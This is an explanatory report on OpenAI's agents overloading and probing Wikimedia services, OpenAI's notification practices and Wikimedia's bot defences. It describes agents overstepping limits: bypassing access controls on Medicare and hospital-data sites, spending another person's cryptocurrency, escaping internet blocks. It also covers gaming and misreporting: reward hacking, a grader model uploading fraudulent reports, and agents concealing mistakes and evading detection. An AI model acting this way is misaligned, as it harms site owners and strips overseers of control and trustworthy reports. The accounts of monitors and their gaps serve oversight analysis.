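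AI researchers call a system "misaligned" when its behaviour departs from what its developers intended. The term suggests a problem with training, which is consistent with OpenAI's evidence, but it can also make an incident sound as if it concerns only researchers. OpenAI said that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question". It handled the wiki activity that way, even though DseWiki's moderator was left with pages to delete. It treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident.

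OpenAI described its models' actions in the breach as "unintended," the term that requires the fewest assumptions about the agents. The description is probably accurate, since the company gained nothing from having its agents cheat on its own tests. But unintended actions can still be foreseeable, and OpenAI wrote that reward hacking is a long-standing problem that it has studied for about a decade.

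METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to avoid detection. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent did both. Scoring a case this way requires evidence of the agent's reasoning, which nobody has published for the agents on Wikimedia's sites.

Of the three words, "misaligned" seems to fit the changes to the citation tool and the attempts on Etherpad best, if the agents were OpenAI's and OpenAI had not approved such methods. It may be the wrong word for most of the traffic. If OpenAI allowed its agents to read Wikidata and rewarded them only for correct answers, then an agent that sent hundreds of queries was doing what its training encouraged, and the mistake was OpenAI's for not setting a suitable limit.

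## How OpenAI responded

OpenAI has published only a few sentences about Wikimedia's findings. It has published much more about its agents' behaviour on other organisations' websites, including how it looks for such cases and when it tells the people affected. Those accounts help explain why Wikimedia may have had to discover the activity itself.

### What OpenAI said about Wikimedia

OpenAI did not respond to The Record on 5 October but soon replied to Reuters. Tuoi Tre News' *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI's rogue agents possibly tied to data service disruption* (2026) carried the story at 10:54 on 6 October in Vietnam, still the evening of 5 October in California.

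OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri thanked Wikimedia for its findings and promised to share relevant information. He did not say whether OpenAI would share it with the public or only with Wikimedia. In the remarks Reuters published, he also did not explain what the agents had been doing or apologize. An apology might have been premature if OpenAI had not yet confirmed that the agents were its own.

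On 7 October, OpenAI added that it had not established any effect on Wikimedia's operations in May. It does not appear to have published anything more specific about the case since.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico in an interview on the day of Wikimedia's statement that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Greig quotes this at the end of his article on Wikimedia but does not say that Altman was asked about Wikimedia, so it is safer to read it as Altman's general view.

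### Whether OpenAI warned Wikimedia first

There is no public sign that OpenAI told Wikimedia about the agents before 5 October. Muncaster reports that Selena Deckelmann, who wrote Wikimedia's statement, said her team began to investigate after reading reports about agents on other websites. She would have had good reason to mention a warning from OpenAI, since it would have saved her staff some of the work of identifying who ran the agents. The Foundation also wrote that it "believes" OpenAI operated them, which suggests that OpenAI had not confirmed it.

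Wikimedia therefore probably found the activity without OpenAI's help. But OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September and has not publicly named most of them, so Wikimedia may have been one of them. A message could also have gone to a general inbox and never reached Deckelmann's team.

If OpenAI sent no warning, it may not have found the activity yet, or it may have found some of it and decided that it did not require a notice.

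### When OpenAI sends a notice

In an update on 30 September, OpenAI described when it notifies organisations about its agents. According to Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, it does so when a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of the organisation's systems or services. OpenAI says it prefers to send a notice in doubtful cases, such as when it can't tell whether an organisation meant its data to be public. Receiving a notice therefore does not mean that an agent saw private information or broke into anything.

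OpenAI sorts its cases into five groups: agents got around access controls, used login credentials that other people had exposed, sent input that a server would mistake for commands, reached the internals of running software, or posted on third-party websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam". Some of the affected sites belong to governments, universities and agencies. OpenAI says this is partly because agents doing research tend to look for authoritative public sources.

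These criteria do not fit the Wikimedia case well. The sandbox edits could count as agent spam, but a few test edits might seem too trivial to report. The attempts on Etherpad failed, so the agents did not bypass its security. The millions of requests would qualify only if they affected the availability of Wikimedia's services, which OpenAI cannot easily judge from its own records.

OpenAI could therefore apply its criteria carefully and still never tell a website's owner that its agents had sent the site millions of requests. A threshold based on the number of requests would fix this, because OpenAI can count requests without knowing anything about the site's servers.

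The contents of a notice are less clear. The most useful details for a website's owner would be the times of the requests, the network addresses they came from and the text of any queries, because the owner could search its own logs for them. The notice would also have to arrive before the owner deletes those logs, which for network addresses at Wikimedia is usually within 90 days.

OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September, which appears to be the latest total it has published. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the same figure six days later. The true number is higher, because OpenAI found a further case in Australia on 29 September and notified the government concerned.

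### The Medicare portal

Australia is the best-documented test of how OpenAI's notices work in practice. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. One of the tasks behind the Australian cases was finding how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says its agents did not access any individual patient's records.

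OpenAI's review found the activity in mid-August. The company notified the Australian agencies involved roughly four to six weeks later, between 10 and 24 September. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that it used a general email address, and Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) similarly describes a message to a public inbox.

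Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after speaking to Altman by phone. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that how it did so was also unacceptable (Mcguirk, 2026, *Australia's prime minister criticizes OpenAI over government website security breach*).

Albanese's complaint is hard to answer. An agent that gets past an access control is the clearest case for a notice under OpenAI's own criteria, so the company had little need to deliberate about sending one. It did need time to work out what the agent had done, but a short early message, with details to follow, would have let the agency check its logs and close the security gap.

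OpenAI has accepted much of this criticism. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, the company apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that he conceded in that appearance that OpenAI had botched its handling of the incident. The company also offered Australia credits from its US$1 billion Daybreak fund and set up a taskforce due to make recommendations by the end of the year.

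OpenAI was quicker to report the case it found on 29 September, giving notice within days of discovery rather than weeks. Its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June and obtained historical bushfire data that was not public. OpenAI told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). However, OpenAI had still taken about three months to discover the access.

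### The published cases

OpenAI also publishes reports on individual incidents, a practice it adopted after the outcry over the German wiki. In the statement that Engadget reproduces, it wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for when and how it shares such incidents. It released six reports on 16 September. The behaviours they describe include attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The accompanying framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, noted that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues.

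Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that 19 cases had been published by 16 October. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

It is unclear whether Wikimedia is among the 19. The four newest cases involve financial, medical and government data, which does not suggest Wikimedia, but OpenAI's reports do not always name the website. The list of 19 is much shorter than the list of organisations that have received notices, so Wikimedia's absence from it would not mean that OpenAI had cleared its agents.

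In one of the newest cases, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. The website blocked the model at first, but it got past the site's access controls. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical, then went ahead. OpenAI's checks had been missing behavior like this. The automated grader did not consistently treat it as a problem, and marked some of the answers correct.

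In another case, on 26 June, an agent found access to someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to make a payment. It first questioned whether it had permission, then reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September.

Both agents had written down their doubts, so a monitor that read their reasoning could have raised an alarm the same day. An agent that sends Wikidata 500 queries in an afternoon may have no such doubts. If OpenAI had allowed it to use the website, its reasoning might contain nothing that looks wrong.

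### The search through old records

OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records from training and testing. It estimates that a person would need some 66 million years to read that much plain text. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the review uses roughly 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. That is about US$3 an hour per processor, so most of the money probably goes on computing.

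The review begins with a broad search. AI systems then narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators examine what is left. Some filtering is unavoidable with so much data, but each pass can discard real cases along with false alarms. If each pass kept 90% of the real cases, and the mistakes were independent, about 73% would reach the investigators (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The accounts of the review quoted in the press do not include OpenAI's actual error rates.

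OpenAI is working backwards through the records month by month, so it would reach May after June and July. This may be one reason it said so little about Wikimedia in early October. Zahn reports that, a month into the review, OpenAI had found no other compromise on the scale of the Hugging Face breach but expected to find more cases and send more notices.

The scale of the search is a fair explanation for the slow discovery, but OpenAI created much of the difficulty by running the agents first and searching most of the records later. Checking each day's records as they arrived would also have cost money, but it could have caught the Medicare breach before the agency's own logs were two months old.

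### The pauses in training

OpenAI has paused some of its training at least twice since the Hugging Face breach. In August, it said it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. Many research projects involving cybersecurity or OpenAI's Astra model also had to wait until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

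In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after another failure to contain an agent. TechSpot mentions the pause but gives no end date, and it is unclear when training resumed.

Pausing a model immediately benefits the owners of other websites because the model stops sending requests. The benefit ends with the pause unless OpenAI changes how it runs its agents before resuming.

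### Changes to internet access and monitoring

In its report on the hospital data, OpenAI wrote that it had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to "all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, from October, describes the monitoring more narrowly, as covering every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

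The block on internet access matters more to Wikimedia than the monitoring, because an agent without access to the live web cannot overload the Wikidata Query Service, whether or not a monitor would have flagged its queries. The block does not cover the agents that OpenAI's customers use, which also visit websites.

A block works only if agents cannot get around it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have direct internet access either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff spotted an escape and cleaned up the affected system, but that agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing.

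METR reported in October that outside testers had also found gaps in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents.

There is modest evidence that detection has since become faster. The most recent of the 19 cases was on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI uses as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI discovered and published this within ten days. One quick discovery does not establish a trend, and the records could still contain undiscovered incidents from October.

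### Voluntary disclosure

OpenAI has disclosed incidents that outsiders might never have found. The owner of the cryptocurrency wallet, for example, would have had little chance of tracing the payment to an AI company's test. OpenAI also brought in outside help early, announcing in July that the security company CrowdStrike was helping to check its account of the Hugging Face breach and that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

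Uncertain attribution is a weaker defence because OpenAI has records of what its own agents did, whereas Wikimedia had to infer from logs and edits who was operating them. OpenAI is mainly uncertain about whether a website's owner had allowed an action and what effect the action had, and it could often settle both by asking the owner.

The critics' best example is the German wiki incident, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the agents for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which is narrower than the allegation about executives. Nolan reported that outsiders then found about a dozen more sites within days, even though they could search only public pages.

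In a letter to Altman on 9 September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that the agents' efforts to evade safeguards were more extensive than OpenAI had disclosed. He was also troubled by reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures. Mowshowitz concluded that AI labs should be required to disclose rogue activity.

The argument for a legal duty to report is strong where a company already knows about an incident, as OpenAI seems to have known about the German wiki. Such a duty could not make a company report activity it had not yet found. Its value to Wikimedia would also depend heavily on the law's wording. A law that copied OpenAI's current criteria would cover a breach like the one in Australia, but it could leave out millions of permitted requests to a non-profit's servers.

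## How automated traffic to Wikimedia grew

OpenAI's agents added to automated traffic that had been growing quickly since at least the start of 2024. Search engines had been crawling Wikipedia for many years by then. AI companies then increased the traffic by copying Wikipedia in bulk to train their models, and chatbots increased it further by fetching pages while answering questions.

### Search engines

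A search engine has to copy a page before listing it, then return regularly to check for changes. *The great decline in Wikipedia pageviews (full version)*, an analysis from the search-engine era, gives an official estimate that automated programs accounted for about 15% of page views. It also suggests that every page might get at least three automated visits a day, which could easily exceed the number of human visits to an obscure page.

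Wikipedia got readers in exchange for the small burden of three automated visits a day. In its draft annual plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation says that nearly 90% of Wikipedia's visitors have historically arrived through Google. Some of them go on to donate or edit. The Foundation estimates that there are 1.5 billion readers a month, 7.7 million donors and 273,000 editors, which is roughly one donor for every 200 readers and one editor for every 5,500.

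### Bulk collection for AI training

Companies that train language models want as much good text as they can get, and those that train image generators want pictures with descriptions. Wikimedia has both, so scrapers try to copy everything.

Foundation staff members Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that the bandwidth used for downloading multimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed most of the increase to programs collecting images from Wikimedia Commons, which held 144 million files.

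This 50% rise is in the bandwidth used for images, video and sound, and excludes article text and Wikidata queries. But it is often given as a rise in Wikimedia's total bandwidth, even in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of staff slides by Petrillo and Müller. Bandwidth measures how much data the servers send, not how many requests they receive, and one long video can use more bandwidth than thousands of articles.

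The extra traffic became noticeable when Jimmy Carter died in December 2024. His English Wikipedia article had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers handled. But many people also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. A few of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some users.

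People caused that surge, but Mueller and colleagues say scrapers had already used some of the spare capacity. Suppose a connection can carry 100 units of data a second and normally carries 40. A popular video that adds another 40 brings the total to 80, and users see no slowdown. If scrapers have raised the normal level to 60, the same video fills the connection.

Scraping has continued, although in theory a scraper needs each file only once. This is partly because new companies keep starting their own collections. Petrillo and Müller add that several teams in one large company may take the same data, sometimes without the company knowing.

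heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* notes that this kind of copying brings Wikimedia neither more visibility nor more visits. Someone who gets an answer from a trained model may never learn that it came from Wikipedia.

### Live fetching for chatbots

A chatbot can also look up pages when someone asks it a question. Each time, it requests a few particular pages instead of the whole site. These requests probably take fewer resources to serve than a scraper's, because people are likely to ask chatbots about the same popular subjects they read about on Wikipedia. But each request may replace a visit by a person.

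Users may see a link to Wikipedia, and some will follow it. Wikimedia has gone to court over this kind of credit. In *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, Rijo (2026) describes the Foundation's brief. The Foundation accepts that training on copied pages can be fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But it argues that a chatbot fetching live pages must obey their licences, which for Wikipedia's text means giving credit. The judge had not yet accepted the brief when Rijo wrote on 2 November.

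A ruling in Wikimedia's favour would do little for Wikidata, because its contributors waive their rights in the facts they enter. A chatbot or an agent can use those facts without naming the source.

### Agents

An agent may open a single article or send hundreds of queries for one task, and it may also write to the site or use the site's tools.

Fortune reported that agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. In the process, they wrote somebody's access key and queries about FBI crime data into a log that anyone could read. They probably did this by adding text to the page's address. If so, the requests could have put a heavy load on the server, which may have treated each altered address as a new page.

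Few good measurements exist of how much web traffic comes from agents. The security company Human Security analysed more than a quadrillion online interactions from 2025, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises its results. AI-driven traffic nearly tripled during the year. Agent traffic grew much faster than training-scraper traffic but remained a tiny share of the total. The data come from the company's own customers, and over 95% of the AI traffic was in retail, media and travel, so they are a poor guide to an encyclopedia's traffic.

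By June 2026, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, was saying that bots had overtaken people online for the first time because of the growth of agents. FlowingData (2026), which quotes him, puts the bots' share nine months earlier at 30%. His explanation is compatible with Human Security's results if most of the growth came in 2026, but the two companies may also define an agent differently. Cloudflare also sells tools for controlling bots.

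A website gets even less from an agent in training than from a chatbot. OpenAI's agents were probably answering practice questions. If so, their answers went to a grading program and no person saw them, so nobody could have clicked on a link, edited a page or donated.

### Why bots cost more per request

Wikimedia has two main data centres and five smaller caching centres around the world. When someone opens an article, the nearest centre checks whether it has a stored, or cached, copy. If so, it sends that copy straight away. Otherwise the request goes to a main data centre, which finds or builds the page, and the caching centre keeps a copy for the next reader.

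Caching works well for human readers because so many of them request the same pages. On 10 September 2025, the day the activist Charlie Kirk was killed, his English Wikipedia article received nearly 15 million visits, according to Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*. Cached copies can answer most such requests. News articles are still harder to serve than other popular articles, because editors update them constantly and each edit makes the cached copies out of date.

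A scraper working through a list of every page gets much less benefit from the cache. Most of the pages on its list are rarely read, so the nearest data centre often has no copy. Storing the page afterwards doesn't help much if the next request comes weeks later.

Mueller and colleagues reported that bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of Wikimedia's most expensive traffic, by which they meant requests to the website that reach the main data centres. The following example uses invented cache rates that reproduce those shares:

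| | Page views | Answered from a cache | Sent to a main data centre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 6,500 | 95% | 325 |
| Bots | 3,500 | 83% | 595 |
| Total | 10,000 | 91% | 920 |

Bots make 595 of the 920 requests that reach the main data centres, or 65%. The cache answers most requests from both bots and people, but 17% of bot page views reach the main data centres, compared with 5% of human page views. If the number of bot views doubled and these rates stayed the same, total page views would rise by 35% and requests to the main data centres by 65%.

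The published shares imply a ratio of about 3.4 if both count requests in the same way, though the real rates may be quite different. The ratio could be higher, because the engineers found the 65% by looking for visitors that did not run JavaScript, the code in web pages that browsers normally run. That test misses bots that use a real browser, which is why the engineers wrote "at least". It may also mistake a few people who have turned JavaScript off for bots.

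Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said in an article carried by LexisNexis that bots crawl the entire site, so Wikimedia has to buy more servers and more memory for caching.

Queries to the Wikidata Query Service are especially demanding because Wikimedia can rarely answer them from a cache. Much of the agents' traffic went to this service and to Wikidata's item pages, most of which probably have few human readers. The agents' average request may therefore have used more server resources than a bot's average page view.

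### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Wikimedia does not seem to have updated the 50% and 65% figures since 2025. Its draft plan reports "unprecedented increases in bot traffic" but gives no percentage.

Bots made more than 88 billion page views in 2025, according to Seets and colleagues. They put human views at an average of 508 million a day over the past decade, or about 185 billion a year. If human views in 2025 were close to that average, bots made about 32% of all views. That is near the engineers' 35%, but both figures depend on how accurately Wikimedia identifies bots.

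Page-view counts leave out requests to Wikimedia's APIs. In March 2026, two months before the query service outage, Tweed (2026) wrote in *New global API rate limits* that around 33% of API requests were unidentified. These requests aren't necessarily abusive, and many probably come from small tools whose programmers never added a label. Tweed, a product manager at the Foundation, also said that automated requests were still putting an unsustainable load on its systems.

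Scrapers also take up engineers' time. One of the Foundation's goals for 2026–27 is to halve the time its reliability engineers spend fighting them, according to *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026).

### The fall in human visits

While bot traffic grew, human page views fell. From March to August 2025, they were 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*.

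Counting human visitors has become harder because some scrapers now imitate them. A jump in traffic from Brazil in May 2025 looked human but turned out to be bots, so Wikimedia improved its filters. If it applied the better filters only to the 2025 figures, some of the apparent fall in human traffic would be due to bots that it had counted as people in 2024.

However, an outside estimate also shows a decline. The analytics company Similarweb found that Wikipedia's monthly visits fell by more than 1.1 billion, or 23%, between 2022 and 2025 (The Signpost, 2026). Spread evenly over three years, that is about 8% a year. Similarweb counts visits, each of which can include several page views, so the close match is partly luck.

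The cause of the fall is less certain. The Foundation mainly blames chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines show above their links. The Signpost's contributor calls this explanation "convenient" and suspects a deeper change between generations. Both could be right, since Wikimedia loses a visit whether a young person watches videos instead of reading or an older one reads Google's summary. The Foundation expects the trend to continue. According to Datta, its target is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December.

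404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors. If readership fell by 8% and the remaining readers donated at the same rate, Wikimedia would lose about 600,000 of its 7.7 million donors. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because people satisfied with a two-line summary may have been unlikely to donate anyway.

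A fall in readership would save the Foundation little money. In the caching example, an 8% fall in human views removes only 26 of the 920 requests to the main data centres, or about 3%.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

Constellation Research's *Wikimedia Enterprise adds more LLM providers* (2026) lists three ways to get data through the Foundation's paid service: downloading a snapshot (a copy of a whole project at one moment), requesting individual articles as needed, or receiving a continuous stream of changes. A company that loads a snapshot and then follows the stream has an up-to-date copy on its own computers and doesn't need to keep fetching pages.

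Google became Wikimedia Enterprise's first big customer in 2022. On 15 January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* added Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity to the public list. It also named five smaller customers: Ecosia, Nomic, Pleias, ProRata and Reef Media. Wikimedia did not disclose the financial terms, according to MediaPost's *Wikipedia Secures AI Deals With Amazon, Meta, Microsoft As Human Traffic Declines*.

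Malay Mail (2026) described OpenAI as "notably absent" from the list, and no deal has been announced since. Its absence does not quite prove that it doesn't pay, because a company can be a customer for some time without the public knowing. In January, the Foundation described Amazon and Meta as existing partners, although it had not named them before.

### Whether a paid feed would have prevented the agents' requests

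A feed could have replaced much of the agents' reading of Wikipedia. OpenAI's agents opened websites through a central service, which the company could have set to answer requests for Wikipedia articles from a copy it kept itself. This might have kept millions of page requests from reaching Wikimedia.

The queries would have taken more work, because none of Enterprise's three forms of access can run searches such as one for every chemist born in Vienna. OpenAI would also have had to run its own query service. It could easily have done so, because Wikimedia publishes free copies of Wikidata that even a good desktop computer can load.

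A free copy was available, so the price of Enterprise can't explain why OpenAI didn't use a copy for these queries. Other scrapers also ignore convenient alternatives. Birgit Müller, who co-wrote the engineers' article, said in its comments that scrapers take material that Enterprise or the free downloads already supply. She thought their owners preferred a single tool that works on any website. *AI Scrapers vs Wikibase* (Miller, 2025) describes the same problem with a much smaller database that runs on Wikidata's software. Miller's group offers bulk downloads and a query service, but scrapers collected its web pages anyway.

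Scraping was easier to justify for Wikimedia Commons. HaeB, a member of The Signpost's team, noted in April 2025 that Wikimedia had not published a bulk download of Commons files for over a decade and that Enterprise did not seem to sell one. Müller replied that a bulk download might help researchers and volunteer developers but would not necessarily satisfy a growing industry. Wikimedia's updated rules asked people to download media at no more than 25 megabits per second. At that speed, copying just the text and media used in Wikipedia's articles, which Seets and colleagues put at about 775 terabytes, would take nearly eight years.

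A contract between two companies does not determine where an agent looks for an answer. An agent that learned Wikidata's public address in training may send requests there unless its developer redirects or blocks them. The developer's other teams may also not know about the contract. OpenAI would have needed both a local copy and a rule in its own systems that sent the agents to it.

A feed of Wikimedia's data would not have removed the reason for the changes to the citation tool or the attempts to use Etherpad as a proxy. In both cases the agents were trying to get pages from other websites, which Wikimedia Enterprise doesn't sell.

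## How Wikimedia identifies and limits automated traffic

Many programs collect data from Wikimedia's live servers even when a bulk copy would be enough, so Wikimedia has to decide which of their requests to answer. A query to the Wikidata Query Service can go through about five kinds of check. For example, an agent on a rented cloud computer might write a short Python program to request a list of every chemist born in Vienna.

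### The User-Agent policy

Wikimedia first checks the program's User-Agent string, a label that identifies the program. Wikimedia's policy requires any program other than a browser to include a distinctive name and an email or web address for its operator. If the agent doesn't set the string, the Python library it uses will probably fill in the library's own name, which many unrelated programs share.

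Wikimedia seldom enforced this policy until August 2025, when its engineers decided their leniency had become "unsustainable". They set out a schedule in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Block traffic from user-agents not honoring our policy*. Wikimedia would limit requests without a label to one per second from each address on 11 August and block them completely a week later. The deadline for requests with a library's default label was 25 August.

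The enforcement also blocked programs that Wikimedia wanted to allow. The Wikimedia Commons app for Android could no longer look up nearby places, because it used two components to send requests and only one of them set a label. People could not log in to the Foundation's own community blog. The servers sent a plain-text explanation with each refusal, but many programs fail when they receive anything other than structured data, so users of OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning and matching data, did not see the explanation.

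The query service had an exemption for nearly six months because some databases that pass parts of queries to it used software that could not set a suitable label. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Find a solution for SPARQL federation that is blocked*, the exemption ended in February 2026. A researcher then found that code written the year before had stopped working. Adding a label to the script did not help, because a separate database server sent the request to Wikidata. The queries worked again only after that server's software was upgraded.

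The exemption had ended by May, so the scrapers that overloaded the service that month presumably had labels that Wikimedia accepted. A programmer or an agent can easily write such a label after reading the error message, which asks for a User-Agent. Wikitech's *Bot traffic*, part of Wikimedia's technical documentation, says that malicious operators have repeatedly copied the labels of well-known bots to avoid bans.

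### Checks at the network edge

The servers at the edge of Wikimedia's network can also check things that are harder to fake than a label. Code changes listed on Wikimedia Phabricator show that in 2025 engineers added a lookup that marks whether a request comes from a data centre. The agent's rented computer has a data centre's address, which someone reading Wikipedia at home rarely has.

Engineers also prepared to switch on JA3N fingerprinting across the whole edge network. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends a list of the encryption methods and options it supports. JA3N condenses that list into a short code. Python and Google Chrome send different lists, so a Python program that labels itself as Chrome has a code that doesn't match Chrome's.

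An agent that uses a real browser passes this test, and agents on the German wiki had installed Chromium. An operator can also hide a data centre's address by sending requests through residential proxies, which are ordinary home internet connections. In March 2026, bots using such connections slowed Wikimedia's test site so much that pages took minutes to load, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Beta cluster is being crawled to death by bot traffic* (2026). Blocking a home address is risky because its next request may come from a reader.

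### Rules written by engineers

If a harmful program passes the automatic checks, engineers can use a tool called requestctl to write a rule based on features its requests share. The edge servers then slow down or refuse any request that matches the rule. In October 2025, engineers on Wikimedia Phabricator were working to let these rules limit clients by properties other than network address.

Such a rule can stop a scraper that changes its address every few minutes if something else about its requests stays the same. But an engineer has to notice the pattern first. In May, engineers didn't find the scraper that earlier limits had missed until the fourth day of the outage. A redesign document from the same month, cited by Novaknown, describes the query service as poorly observable, which helps explain the delay.

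A rule can also match too much traffic and affect ordinary users. Engineers can check for this by testing the rule against past requests, but they may not have time during an outage.

### The January 2026 block

At about 10:00 UTC one day in January 2026, a scraper put the query service under heavy load. At the worst point, most queries returned errors. Two hours later, engineers added a rule to block bots, and the service recovered. The number of queries then fell so sharply that the engineers realised the rule was also blocking legitimate users. They relaxed it at about 14:10.

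When the scraping started again, an engineer restored the stricter rule. One person it affected ran a small automated program that made two requests an hour. The program's label gave its name and a web address, as the policy requires, but every request had failed for four hours. Even if each query had run for the full 60 seconds the service allows, the program would have used only two minutes of processing time an hour.

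The error message, dated 27 January, told the program's owner to respect Wikimedia's robot policy. The engineer admitted that this was the wrong message and said he had applied the block "hastily as the service was completely down". He loosened the rule, found that it was still too strict, and loosened it again.

As a workaround, the owner had tried sending the label in an additional field. This worked from the owner's own computer but not when the program ran on GitHub, a service for storing and running code. The rule therefore probably depended on where a request came from as well as its label.

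Engineers could see from a graph that the first version of the rule was blocking too much, because it removed a large share of all queries. Blocking a program that makes two requests an hour would never show up on such a graph. Its owner had to notice the failure, find the right page on Wikimedia's task tracker and explain the problem. Some people in the same position will have given up, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many legitimate users a block affects.

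Other operators had trouble at about the same time. The company Geneea used Wikimedia's software to keep its own copy of Wikidata up to date. It reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikidata updater from wikidata-query-rdf is blocked* (2026) that Wikimedia was blocking the updater, even though its label gave full contact details. The block was unfortunate because a company with its own copy can run queries without using Wikimedia's servers.

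The case of the Wiki Education Dashboard, a website that supports classes whose students edit Wikipedia, is less clear. On 8 January, people could not log in to it because it had hit a rate limit. A respondent in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wiki Education Dashboard being rate-limited for OAuth login and token fetching* (2026) attributed this to a label that did not follow the policy. The limit was working as designed, although it was not aimed at teachers and students.

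### Rate limits for each client

A rate limit counts each client's requests and refuses any beyond a maximum, so nobody has to recognise a bad program. In 2025, Petrillo and Müller's slides set out a plan for different levels of access, and Wikimedia began introducing these levels across its APIs in March 2026. The first limits took effect on 12 March, according to an announcement on the developers' mailing list, Wikitech-l (2026).

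*Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits*, Wikimedia's documentation page, gave these figures in late March 2026:

| Client | Requests per hour |
|---|---:|
| Program identified only by its IP address | 500 |
| Browser, not logged in | 1,000 |
| Logged-in program | 10,000 |
| Program with a proper label, not logged in | "low", number not yet set |
| Logged-in browser | "medium", number not yet set |
| Approved bot, tool on Wikimedia's own cloud, or known client | "very high" |

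Wikimedia described the limits as experimental, so the numbers may have changed. The limits are much stricter than its earlier guidance. In December 2025, Wikitech's *Robot policy* asked programs that were not logged in to stay below five requests a second to the main API, which would allow almost 18,000 an hour.

A client that stays under its limit can still send many requests over several months. The Foundation attributed "millions" of API requests to OpenAI's agents. If there were 5 million, spread evenly over 180 days, that would be about 1,160 an hour, which three unidentified addresses could send without reaching their limits. The limits are more useful against a sudden burst, such as 100,000 requests in an hour, which would require 200 addresses.

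Limits on editing have the same weakness. Most Wikimedia projects allow logged-out users eight edits a minute. At that rate, a single user could make 13,000 edits, the number DseWiki received in its worst week, in about 27 hours. Volunteers who notice and block an account matter more than the limit.

Counting by client also requires a way to tell clients apart. Tools on Wikimedia's own cloud share one network address, so Wikimedia would have counted them all as a single client. Engineers explained on Wikimedia Phabricator that they decided to count by label instead, assuming that nobody on the cloud would send random labels. That assumption would be unsafe on the wider internet, where a scraper could get a new allowance with every request by inventing a new label.

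The limits also overlap with older ones. Wikimedia Phabricator's *What layers of the MediaWiki traffic stack involve rate limiting?* lists two separate rate-limiting systems in the wiki software alone. Another, at the API gateway, had special settings for just 12 clients. Several of these systems can return the same "too many requests" error, so a programmer may not know which limit a program has reached.

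### Limits inside the query service

If the agent's query gets past the edge servers, it reaches the query service's own throttle. This throttle can measure how long each client's queries take to run, which the edge servers cannot do when a query first arrives. It can therefore slow down a client that sends only a few very demanding queries.

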